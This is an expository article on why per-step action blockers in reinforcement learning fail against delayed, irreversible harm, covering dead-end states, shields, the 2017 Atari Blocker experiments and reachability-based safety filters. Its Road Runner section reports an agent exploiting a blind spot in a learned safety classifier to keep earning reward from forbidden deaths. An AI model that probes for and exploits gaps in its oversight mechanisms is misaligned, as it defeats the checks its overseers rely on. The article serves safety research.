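# Why blocking one action at a time fails against delayed, irreversible harm

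## What a one-step action blocker is and when it acts too late

An action blocker is a safety mechanism for a program that acts autonomously. It sits between the program and what the program acts on (a game, a vehicle, a file system), checks each action before it takes effect, and stops those it classes as dangerous. It is appealing partly because it only has to identify bad actions, so nobody needs to understand or trust the program.

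The simplest action blocker is a one-step blocker, which refuses an action only if its immediate result is catastrophic. It will keep a robot from stepping off a ledge, because the last step before the fall is also the last chance to prevent it. In many accidents, the last chance comes earlier. For example, a slight change of heading can make a ship certain to run aground minutes later. A one-step blocker allows the order to change heading because the immediate result is harmless, and by the time it refuses an order, the ship can no longer avoid running aground.

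### Agents, states and blockers

Much of the research on blockers comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. At each step, the agent's surroundings are in some state, the agent chooses an action, and a transition leads to the next state. Transitions are deterministic if the same action in the same state always has the same result. Otherwise, the next state is random, with fixed probabilities. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The standard model of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a state must contain everything about the past that still matters.

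A blocker adds one component to this loop. When the agent proposes an action, the blocker tests that action in the current state, and the agent takes it only if it passes. If the blocker refuses, the agent must do something else, even if it only waits. A shield also supplies that alternative by replacing the unsafe action with a safe one while the agent runs.

A catastrophe can be divided into three stages. First, the agent takes the triggering action, after which nothing can prevent the catastrophe. This puts the agent in a dead-end state, where the catastrophe will happen whatever it does next, though it may take many steps. The visible catastrophe comes last. For the robot on the ledge, the fatal step leads straight to the fall, with no delay. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calls such catastrophes locally avoidable, because changing the action just beforehand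 would still prevent them. For the ship, several minutes pass between the triggering action and the visible catastrophe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls dead-end states irrecoverable, and *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) describes their existence as a major challenge for safe reinforcement learning. The agent should stay in the safe set, which contains the states from which at least one course of action avoids the catastrophe for good. An agent in the safe set can still reach the catastrophe if it chooses badly. When transitions are deterministic, every state is catastrophic, a dead-end or in the safe set. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) starts from this partition.

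### A raft above a waterfall

In a simple example, an agent is on a raft in a river of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with a waterfall in cell 6. In cells 0 to 2 there is no current, and the agent can paddle one cell forward, paddle one cell back or stay put (paddling back in cell 0 does nothing). From cell 3 on, the current carries the raft one cell forward at each step, whatever the agent does.

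With a one-step blocker on the raft, the agent paddles forward from cell 0. The move to cell 1 ends in calm water, so the blocker allows it. It also allows the moves from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. In cell 3 the agent tries to turn back, but the raft still slides on to 4 and then to 5. The blocker first refuses an action in cell 5, where paddling forward, paddling back and holding still all lead over the waterfall. It correctly refuses all three, but it has no safe action to offer instead. The triggering action was the move from 2 to 3, three steps earlier.

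An obvious fix is to look further ahead. A check with a lookahead horizon of *h* steps counts the proposed action as the first step, tries every way of continuing for the remaining *h* − 1 steps, and blocks the action if every continuation ends at the waterfall.

| Lookahead horizon | First refusal | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 5, every action | No |
| 2 | Cell 4, every action | No |
| 3 | Cell 3, every action | No |
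| 4 | Cell 2, paddling forward only | Yes |

With a horizon of three steps, the check allows the move into cell 3 because it follows the raft only as far as cell 5 and detects no harm. It needs a fourth step to reach the waterfall and block the move. Extending the horizon beyond four doesn't make the check more restrictive, because staying in cell 2 avoids the waterfall however far ahead the check looks.

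*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a measure for this delay: a state is *k*-irrecoverable if it is certain to lead to an unsafe state within *k* steps regardless of control. Cell 3 is 3-irrecoverable, so the check must look four steps ahead, counting the action that leads there. Thomas and colleagues assume that *k* has an upper limit across all the dead-end states of a problem. A planner with a perfect model and a horizon that covers the limit can then avoid them all. But a hundred cells of fast water above the fall would require a horizon of 101, and a learned model's errors compound as the horizon grows because it feeds its own imperfect predictions back in as inputs.

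Sometimes the delay has no upper limit. Suppose the current from cell 3 on pushes the raft forward with probability one half at each step. The raft is still certain to go over eventually. But a four-step check on the move from 2 to 3 gives only a one-in-eight chance of going over, because that takes three pushes in a row, and a ten-step check gives about 91%. A rule that blocks only certain catastrophes would allow the move at every finite horizon. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) built this kind of delay into a toy navigation task called Life-Gate. An agent that enters the dead-end region may continue for a random number of steps, taking actions that cannot save it, before it reaches a "death gate".

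### Why a more accurate blocker fails in the same way

The raft's blocker made no mistakes, and the same failure occurs wherever an action leads from a safe state to a dead-end state *d* that is not itself catastrophic. A one-step blocker tests whether *d* is catastrophic. Because it isn't, a perfectly accurate blocker must allow the action, and a blocker that refuses has made an error by the standard its designers set. Better training data or a larger classifier will make the blocker more accurate and so, if anything, more likely to allow the action. A less accurate blocker might stop the agent by luck, say because cell 3 looks a lot like cell 5, but that isn't reliable protection.

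Adding a safety margin helps only if it covers all of cells 3, 4 and 5. If the designer adds only cell 5 to the off-limits cells, the blocker refuses earlier, in cell 4, but every action there leads to cell 5, so refusing is just as useless. A designer who knows how wide the margin must be has already worked out where the dead-ends are. Putting cell 2 off limits too would make the margin too wide, because the agent could have used that stretch of river safely.

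A human overseer who knew the river would refuse the move from 2 to 3, and a classifier could learn to imitate the overseer. But neither would be a one-step blocker in the sense used here, because the overseer's judgement takes into account what happens after the next state. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) make the corresponding point about formal labels in *RECREG*. They note that a state without the label "unsafe" may still be unsafe to operate in if it carries a high probability of reaching an unsafe state, so they define safety by that probability.

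### The minimum catastrophe probability

That probability needs a definition which does not depend on a horizon. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, write it in two parts, one for states and one for actions (the wording inside the formula is simplified):

$$V_{\min}(s) = \inf_{\pi}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{catastrophe at some time} \mid \text{start in } s)$$

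$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\min}(s')$$

The first line gives the lowest probability of eventual catastrophe that any policy π can achieve from state *s*. The second line averages that probability over the states *s′* that action *a* may lead to, weighted by their transition probabilities. The result, $Q_{\min}(s,a)$, is the action's minimum catastrophe probability, which is the chance that the catastrophe eventually follows even if every later action is the best available for avoiding it.

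In the raft example, $V_{\min}$ is 0 in cells 0 to 2 and 1 from cell 3 on. So in cell 2, the minimum catastrophe probability is 1 for paddling forward and 0 for holding still. The intermittent current doesn't change either number, because the formula has no time limit.

Fatemi and colleagues prove a decomposition of the same quantity that shows exactly what a one-step blocker leaves out. In their medical setting actions are treatments, and the minimum probability of a bad outcome after a treatment is the sum of

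- the probability that the bad outcome follows immediately,
- the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end state,
- the probability that the patient dies later through bad luck, despite the best possible treatment at every step.

A one-step blocker measures only the immediate term. For the raft's move from 2 to 3, that term is 0, the dead-end term is 1, and the bad-luck term is 0. Fatemi and colleagues add that supervised learning from immediate outcomes is not formally guaranteed to recover the sum of these terms. They say that a value function, the standard reinforcement learning tool for adding up long-run consequences, does recover it and can be learned from data.

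Taking the minimum over policies means judging an action by the safest behaviour that could follow it, even if the agent would not behave that way. This puts the refusal at the last point where refusing still works. An agent that always paddles forward is doomed from cell 0, but a check based on that behaviour would refuse even the first move, into calm water. The blocker doesn't need to refuse that early because it can intervene at the next step. The minimum does assume that something will take the safe actions when the time comes. In Goodall and Belardinelli's system, a second policy, trained only to stay safe, takes over whenever the first proposes too risky an action. There can never be more safe states under such a backup policy than under the best policy, and there may be far fewer if training has gone badly.

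### One-step decisions and one-step labels

A blocker that checks one action at a time acts too late if its labels account for only the next step. It doesn't need to plan if the labels already account for later harm. Suppose someone works out the dead-ends in advance and writes "refuse" next to the move from 2 to 3. A blocker that looks up this entry examines a single action and decides in a single step, yet it saves the raft.

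With good enough labels, a per-step check can be proven to keep the agent safe for as long as it runs. By definition, every state in the safe set has at least one action that leads to another state in the set; a state without one would be a dead-end. So if the agent starts in the safe set and the check blocks every action that leaves it, the agent always has an allowed action, and that action leads to another safe state, where the same reasoning applies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) relies on this argument, and Heck and colleagues note that, for classical shields, a simple local mechanism is enough to guarantee global safety.

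The proof depends on four conditions. The first is that the agent starts in the safe set, since a raft launched in cell 4 is lost whatever the check does. The second is that the check observes the full state. Suppose paddling forward is harmless in one of cells 1 and 2 and fatal in the other. If fog makes the two cells look alike, the check must either forbid paddling forward in both or risk allowing the fatal move. The third is that transitions are deterministic, since otherwise a permitted action may have a different result from the one its label was based on.

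Meeting the remaining condition, that the dead-ends are correctly known, takes most of the work. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* explains that once the designer has chosen which states count as catastrophic, the system's dynamics determine which of the others are safe and which are irrecoverable, and so dead-ends. Thomas and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that an engineer could list the irrecoverable states, since that would require knowing those dynamics. Somebody has to calculate the dead-ends from a model, find them by lookahead or infer them from a record of past failures.

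Control engineers have arrived at the same division of labour. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, consider controllers that must respond too fast to simulate the future at every instant. The number of possible trajectories often grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, and estimating the probability of rare accidents takes many samples. They use the long-run probability of staying safe, which an engineer can compute beforehand. At each moment, the controller checks only how the proposed input would change that probability over the next instant. It looks no further ahead than a one-step blocker does, but the probability it uses accounts for long-run safety.

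### How small permitted risks add up

Chance spoils the proof in a way that is easy to underestimate. If no action is entirely free of risk, a blocker has to permit some of it, and a natural rule is to permit anything below a small limit. Let the limit be 0.01% per step and suppose that the agent runs right up against it, independently at each step. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* steps is

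$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^T$$

which comes to about 9.5% over 1,000 steps and about 63% over 10,000. Every single decision respected the limit. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect in controllers that satisfy their safety condition with high probability at each moment: the risk accumulates anyway.

Labels that account for later harm do not solve this by themselves. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can choose a safe action or a risky one with a 10% chance of immediate disaster. In the third, a 10% chance of disaster is unavoidable. Suppose the whole run may carry a risk of at most 20%, and a check permits any action whose minimum catastrophe probability is within that limit. The risky action in the first state has a minimum catastrophe probability of 19% (the immediate 10%, plus 10% of the remaining 90%), so the check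 permits it. The same calculation gives 19% in the second state, so the check permits the risky action there too. An agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 27.1%, which exceeds the limit.

The check failed because it did not track earlier actions. Whether the second risky action is acceptable depends on whether the agent already took the first, and the current state does not record that. To keep computation tractable, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores the risk accumulated before the current state, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The shield can also leave the agent in a state where no action meets the threshold. This cannot happen in the deterministic case, where every safe state has a safe action available.

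One remedy is to divide a fixed total risk among the steps. The chance of at least one catastrophe is at most the sum of the chances at each step, whether or not they are independent, so Goodall and Belardinelli require the per-step limits to add up to no more than the total the designer will tolerate. If an episode has *T* steps and the total is ε, each step's limit can be ε/*T*. A total of 1% over 10,000 steps allows one in a million per step. If a run has no fixed end, the limits must shrink fast enough for their infinite sum to stay within the total, for instance by halving at each step, so the agent is soon allowed almost no risk.

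A blocker can use the permitted risk less wastefully if it keeps a record of the risk already taken, but there is a limit to how well any blocker can do. Heck and colleagues prove this with an example that amounts to the following. A coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the permitted risk for the whole run is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the risk limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end in disaster. If the agent is in the left room and proposes the fatal action, whether its policy is within the limit depends on what it would have done in the right room, which it never entered. Any blocker must therefore either interfere with some policies that meet the limit or pass some that break it. The difficulty disappears only if the permitted risk is zero, and then the blocker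 has to block every action with even a tiny chance of leading to the catastrophe, which may be most of them.

The same researchers measured the effect in small simulated problems. In a power-management task, an agent tries to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. A greedy agent without a shield ended in the bad state 47.9% of the time, against a permitted 1%. A shield that allowed each action to raise the minimum catastrophe probability by a fixed amount permitted practically every action, and the rate stayed at 47.9%. A classical shield, which refused any increase, brought the rate to zero and permitted 77.1% of actions. A shield that took the agent's history into account kept the rate to 1.0% and permitted 79.0%. The fixed allowance is hard to tune, as Heck and colleagues note, so a stricter one might have performed better here. On one of their drone-delivery tasks,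 a fixed-allowance shield kept a greedy agent's crash rate to 0.1% when the limit was 1%. But when the limit was 20%, the agent crashed 24.0% of the time, the same rate as with no shield.

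## The Atari Blocker of 2017 and the catastrophes it left out

A blocker needs labels, and the most direct way to get them is for a person to watch the agent and stop it before each mistake. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tried this with agents learning to play Atari games. They wanted an agent to learn its task without causing a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this, because an agent learning by trial and error has to cause a catastrophe, or something much like it, before it learns to avoid one.

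### From a human overseer to a trained Blocker

In HIRL (Human Intervention RL), a human overseer sits between the agent and the game. At each step, the overseer sees the current state and the agent's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward. All other actions go through. The system stores each state and proposed action, along with whether the overseer blocked the action.

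This phase lasted 4.5 hours, with the game slowed to a speed a person could follow. Saunders and his co-author Girish Sastry were the overseers. They then paused the game and trained a convolutional neural network, a standard type of image classifier, to predict their decisions. This classifier, which they called the Blocker, took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, at normal speed.

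The Blocker scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 and blocks any that scores above a threshold. A missed catastrophe is far worse than a needless block, so the threshold should be low. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold, at which the Blocker stops many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game.

The Blocker also has to replace each blocked action, and the researchers took shortcuts in choosing the replacements. In Pong, the replacement was always "Up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's own action without the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until it proposed an action the Blocker allowed. The Blocker never blocked the action it rated least dangerous, so the agent always had at least one option.

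### Results in three games

Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not enter a "Catastrophe Zone" near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, the agent must not lose a life on Level 1.

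Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, HIRL cut the death rate fiftyfold, from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but the rate was still far from zero.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on. One of these had previously earned rewards for entering the Catastrophe Zone, and the Blocker stopped every attempt.

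Penalties alone did not work nearly as well as blocking. The researchers also trained agents that were penalized for catastrophes but never blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them.

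In Pong, the agent kept attempting the catastrophe because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. Once an agent avoids the catastrophe zone, it stops gathering experience of how bad the zone is, and eventually it tries the zone again. To check this, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked agent still attempted the catastrophe, and found a rate of about 0.012 times per episode. The rate fell to 0.003 when they switched learning off, and to zero when they also made the agent always take its top-ranked action. So the Blocker has to stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning, even if the agent seems to have learned to avoid the zone.

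### The Road Runner failure was a classification error

The first Road Runner Blocker failed badly, but delay was not the cause. Agents that learn Road Runner often discover that dying at the right moment on Level 1 lets them repeat part of the level, where they score more than they would on Level 2. The Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare early in training. But after 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote.

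Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker missed these deaths because the corner looked different from anything in its training data. The agent had in effect been searching at random for cases the Blocker would miss, and because dying earned a high reward, it kept using the one it found. The Blocker let through actions that met its own standard for blocking.

The effect of correcting the labels supports this diagnosis. The researchers spent 20 minutes fixing labeling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, although the new Blocker looked no further ahead than the old one. More accurate labels under the same standard can't help when the fatal action is harmless by that standard, as with the raft's move from cell 2 to cell 3.

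*Q&A with William Saunders (2020)* concludes that if the agent meets some kinds of situation only late in training, the human can hand over to a Blocker early only if something detects the new situations and calls the human back. Otherwise, the human has to watch throughout.

### Why the experiments left out delayed catastrophes

The researchers chose the catastrophes in these experiments because they were all locally avoidable. A Pong paddle about to enter the Catastrophe Zone can still move up. Losing a point in the same game is their example of a non-local catastrophe. Just before the agent loses the point, it often can't do anything to prevent the loss, because it made the critical error hundreds of frames earlier.

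HIRL allows the overseer to block the earlier error. It defines a catastrophic action as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, so an overseer can object to an action because of what it will lead to much later. But the overseer's ability to recognise such actions limits what the scheme can block. In *Modular ("agent-agnostic") Human-in-the-loop RL*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the idea, Evans lists the assumption that the human recognises catastrophic actions before the outcome.

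Evans's *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently* shows that the Catastrophe Zone left the Pong Blocker little to learn. The human had never let the paddle get closer to the zone than 20 on the paper's scale, so the Blocker had to block "Down" just above 20 and allow every action from about 23 upwards. Below 20, where it had no training data, it correctly blocked "Down" but also blocked most "Up" moves. Blocking "Up" there was pointless, because a Blocker can only change the agent's action and can't halt the game.

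The slides also name two harder cases. One is a truck speeding on a slippery road, where braking at the last moment comes too late. The other is any Atari game where an agent must play very well from the start to score points without ever dying. Evans thinks blocking is unlikely to work in such games. He suggests that overseers could block well before an action becomes dangerous, which would allow for human error and might give the classifier a simpler rule to learn. For delayed harm, however, the overseer would have to know how far in advance to block, as with the raft.

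### What the overseer would have to know

Suppose a Pong paddle can move 2 pixels per frame and must travel 90 pixels to meet a ball that will arrive in 45 frames (the numbers are invented). If the paddle starts now at full speed, it arrives just in time. If it stays still for one frame, it can cover only 88 pixels in the remaining 44, so it misses the ball and loses the point. Staying still was the triggering action, but nothing on the screen looks wrong for more than 40 frames afterwards.

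To block that action, the overseer must predict where the ball will arrive, including any bounces, and know how far the paddle can travel in that time. An error made hundreds of frames earlier can be even harder to spot, because it may lie in a previous shot, and judging a shot requires predicting the opponent's reply. The overseer therefore needs considerable skill at the game, which Saunders and colleagues say is unnecessary for locally avoidable catastrophes.

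The overseer also has to supply a better action. "Up" always leads away from the Catastrophe Zone, but it is the wrong move if the ball is heading for the bottom of the screen. Road Runner's rule of letting the agent choose again doesn't solve this either, because it relies on the Blocker's scores to tell good alternatives from bad ones. In a dead-end state, it lets through the action that looks least dangerous.

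This weakens one of the scheme's main attractions. Saunders says in *Q&A with William Saunders* that in many situations it is easier to check whether an action is safe than to specify the best action. That is plainly true of the Catastrophe Zone. But if one idle frame can lose the point, checking whether an action is safe requires knowing which moves can still save the point, which is close to knowing how to play.

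The overseer's knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, though. Evans reports a result for a human who can only estimate the long-run value of each action. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the true long-run value of action *a* in state *s*, assuming the best possible play afterwards, and let $Q_H(s,a)$ be the human's estimate, which is never wrong by more than β. Then there is a way of blocking that never stops the best action and never lets through an action more than 4β worse than the best. One rule that achieves this is to block *a* whenever

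$$Q_H(s,a) < \max_{a'} Q_H(s,a') - 2\beta$$

The human can underrate the best action by up to β and overrate a rival by up to β. The best action therefore trails by at most 2β in the human's estimates, so the rule never blocks it. An action that passes trails the human's favourite by at most 2β in those estimates, and estimation errors can add at most another 2β, so it is at most 4β worse than the best action.

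Because these values include everything that happens later, the rule can block a triggering action however long the delay before the harm. If a lost point counts as a loss of 1 and β is 0.1, the rule blocks any action that lowers the long-run score by more than 0.4 of a point, including the idle frame that makes losing the point certain. This requires the human to judge every action to within a tenth of a point.

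The values must also give full weight to distant losses, but reinforcement learning usually discounts them. Saunders and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step for their agents, which would shrink the loss of one point 300 steps away to about 0.05. An overseer with β = 0.1 could not reliably act on such a small difference between a sound move and a fatal one.

Even perfect labels might not have been enough for the Atari Blocker, because its only input was the proposed action and a single colour image of the screen, 105 by 80 pixels. One image shows whether a paddle is near the bottom. It also shows where the ball is, but not which way the ball is moving, so two situations that need opposite decisions can look identical.

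### The cost of human labels

Even for simple catastrophes, labelling takes a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's total time *C* with the formula

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time that the human needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each one that shows a catastrophic action, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough:

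$$0.8\ \text{s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900\ \text{s} \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}$$

Collecting the examples took this little time because the untrained agent kept heading for the Catastrophe Zone. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Starting with an agent that already behaved this way, the researchers would have needed 9.6 million seconds to collect the same 120 examples. That is about 110 days of continuous watching, or most of a year at eight hours a day. A human must therefore watch a careful agent for longer to collect examples of what it should not do.

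The problem was milder in Space Invaders. When the overseer blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and rarely went near the other two. Collecting examples for all three barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The researchers avoided this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

The alternative, having a human watch all of training, would take more human time. In a later summary of the work, Saunders and colleagues say that the overseer labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in 4 hours, and that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. But at 40,000 frames every 4 hours, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The figures would agree if the 40,000 were the agent's decisions rather than game frames, since the agent made one decision for every four frames.

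A human has to watch for even longer when catastrophes are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge it could fall from. Watching that many frames would take a human at least a year.

Delay would probably raise two of the three terms in the formula, because the overseer would need longer to judge each observation and the Blocker would need more examples to learn a subtler rule. If Pong had required 10 seconds per observation and 1,200 catastrophic examples, with ρ unchanged, the 4.4 hours would have become about 550 hours.

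### Which proposed improvements would help with delay

Saunders and colleagues end with a list of possible improvements, most of which only save labour. A classifier that learns from fewer examples would lower $N_{\text{cat}}$. An agent that seeks out catastrophes early would lower ρ. Calling the human only when the agent nears danger or unfamiliar territory would leave fewer frames to watch. Agents that learn faster would reach the full range of catastrophes sooner, but could increase the human's workload because they would quickly stop producing catastrophic examples. None of these changes would help an overseer who can't recognise the triggering action.

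The researchers also suggest that overseers could explain what caused each catastrophe, so that a reliable Blocker could be trained on less data. These explanations might also help with delayed harm if they identified an earlier action as the cause, but someone would still have to work out which action that was.

Evans points out that subtle causes are easier to find when humans label recordings instead of intervening live, because they can view the frames in reverse order. In Pong, a labeller could start from the lost point and step back until a different move would have saved it. But a catastrophe has to happen before anyone can label it, so the method limits the number of catastrophes without preventing them all. Evans also suggests training a Blocker this way in simulation, though it would then have to work outside the simulation too.

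The proposal most relevant to delay is model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a world model that predicts what its actions will do. Saunders and colleagues suggest it for a different reason, hoping that an agent could learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them, as chemists know to avoid certain substances that no human has ever been exposed to. But a world model also makes it possible to look several steps ahead, as in the raft example, and have a Blocker that recognises only imminent catastrophes check each predicted state. The human would only have to label the last moments before a catastrophe, which takes no skill, and the model would account for the delay. Later Atari shields use a similar principle, searching ahead exhaustively.

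### A world model added in 2019

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combined a world model with a Blocker, mainly to save human time. The system first learns a model of the environment from 50 episodes of random exploration. For the next 150 episodes, a planner uses the model to choose actions. At each step, it generates random action sequences of length *H*, predicts the total reward of each, and takes the first action of the best one. An ordinary agent without a model then trains on the successful episodes and learns for another 1,000 episodes. A human blocks unsafe actions for up to 1,000 steps at the start, and then a classifier trained on those decisions takes over.

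The researchers tested the system in two small grid worlds, one with squares of fire to avoid and the other with water. They counted how many times each type of agent entered a forbidden square during training:

| Agent | Fire grid | Water grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no Blocker | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary agent with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid agent, no Blocker | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid agent with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

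The world model and the Blocker each reduced catastrophes, and together they did much better than either alone. The planner also produced more useful training data for the Blocker. In the water grid, after 2,000 steps of human oversight, a Blocker trained on the planner's behaviour matched the human's decisions 100% of the time on held-out data, against 86% for one trained on an ordinary agent's behaviour. Prakash and colleagues report that recall, the share of unsafe actions the Blocker caught, averaged 98% with the planner's data and 98.5% without it, which contradicts their statement that the planner's data gave higher recall on average.

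High recall on held-out data did not guarantee safety. The Blocker trained on 1,000 steps of the planner's behaviour caught every unsafe action in the water-grid test. With 1,000-step Blockers in the main experiment, the hybrid agent still entered the water 22 times, probably because it later reached states that the test data didn't cover. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

These results provide little evidence about delayed harm, because an agent enters fire or water in a single move and changing that move always prevents the catastrophe. The planner could in principle have avoided a delayed catastrophe if the harm fell within its horizon and showed up in the predicted reward. The paper gives the horizon only as the symbol *H*, so it is unclear how far ahead the planner looked. The planner also stops after 150 episodes, and for the next 1,000 the agent has only a Blocker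 that checks one action at a time.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) addressed delayed catastrophes in *Look Before You Leap*. They trained a group of classifiers to imitate a human's blocking decisions as part of a model-based system, and report that the system can effectively avoid both local and non-local catastrophes.

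## A braking car and the safe set that accounts for speed

In Pong, an overseer would need great skill to recognise the action that makes a lost point certain. For a car heading towards a wall, one formula is enough. A car moving at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *b* stops after

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 8 m/s every second, the car needs 25 m to stop. If it can't steer and is less than 25 m from the wall at that speed, it is in a dead-end state.

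Suppose a controller decides every 0.1 s whether to keep speed or brake. The car travels 2 m between decisions if it keeps speed, so a one-step blocker allows that until the car is 2 m from the wall. The blocker then allows braking, because after 0.1 s of braking the car is still 4 cm short of the wall. But the car is moving at about 19 m/s and hits the wall an instant later.

A check on the safe set tests whether the car could still stop after the proposed action. Keeping speed uses up 2 m and must leave at least 25 m, so the check refuses it under 27 m. The same calculation at other speeds gives:

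| Speed | Stopping distance | Safe-set check refuses "keep speed" under | One-step blocker refuses it at | Impact speed with the one-step blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 7.25 m | 1 m | 9.2 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 27 m | 2 m | 19.2 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 59.25 m | 3 m | 29.2 m/s |

Searching ahead would also work, but at 20 m/s the search would have to cover 26 steps, because the car takes 2.5 s to stop. A fixed safety margin of 27 m would be far too small at 30 m/s and needlessly large at 10 m/s.

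### Inevitable collision states

Roboticists call the car's dead-end states inevitable collision states. Fraichard and Asama's definition in *Inevitable collision states* covers both moving and fixed obstacles. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 m from a large wall. LaValle notes that at low speeds these states are approximately the same as the collisions themselves, but the region they occupy grows much larger as speed increases. A one-step blocker may therefore be adequate for a slow robot vacuum cleaner but useless for a car.

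Fraichard and Asama apply the idea to robots that can't see everything around them. Such a robot must never enter a state where it couldn't avoid an obstacle it hasn't yet detected. If fog limits the braking car's view to 10 m, the car has to be able to stop within 10 m. With one decision of delay, its safe speed is at most about 12 m/s, even if the road turns out to be empty.

Several obstacles can also trap a robot that could have avoided any one of them alone. A car might have room to swerve left around one obstacle or right around another, but not to get past both when they stand side by side. *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles* (Althoff, Brand and colleagues, 2011) explains that the standard calculation can't treat obstacles separately, so it has to start again whenever a new one appears. The paper modifies the calculation so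 that obstacles can be added one at a time.

### Working backwards from the crash

The stopping-distance formula works because full braking is obviously the best response. Once the car can steer and the walls curve, there is usually no such formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the safe set numerically by computing backwards from known unsafe conditions (*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, 2017).

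The method first gives every state *x* a margin *l(x)*, such as the distance to the wall, which is negative if the car has crashed. The safety value *V(x)* is the smallest margin the car will ever have from that state on, if it does everything possible to keep the margin large. If *f(x,u)* is the state that follows action *u*, then

$$V(x) = \min\left\{\, l(x),\ \max_{u} V(f(x,u)) \right\}$$

The calculation starts by setting *V* equal to *l*, so that only crashed states have negative values. It then repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. Each pass turns a state negative if all its actions lead to states that are already negative. For the car at 20 m/s, the edge of the negative region is about 2 m from the wall after one pass, 9 m after five, 16 m after ten and 25 m after twenty-five. The edge stays at 25 m after that, because a braking car stops within twenty-five time steps.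 The final value is $V = d - v^2/16$, where *d* is the distance to the wall. When *V* is positive, it is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop.

A filter built on *V* lets an action through if the next state has a value of at least zero. Otherwise it substitutes the action that leads to the highest value. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a survey of such methods, calls this filter "perfect" or "least-restrictive" because it overrides only actions that would immediately take the system out of the largest possible safe set. An engineer can design the filter without knowing what task the agent will have.

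The method also treats uncertainty as an opponent. At each step, the controller picks the action with the best worst case, and the opponent then picks the most harmful disturbance within stated bounds. If rain could reduce the car's braking to anything between 5 and 8 m/s², the filter assumes 5. The stopping distance becomes 40 m, and the filter blocks "keep speed" at distances under 42 m, even on dry days.

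### Control barrier functions

The filter based on *V* does nothing until the car reaches the edge of the safe set, and then brakes as hard as it can. If the agent keeps pushing towards the edge, Hsu and colleagues warn, repeated overrides can make the motion erratic. A control barrier function allows the filter to intervene earlier and more gently. It is a function *h(x)* that is zero or positive throughout a safe set, with the further condition that in every state of the set some available control *u* satisfies

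$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

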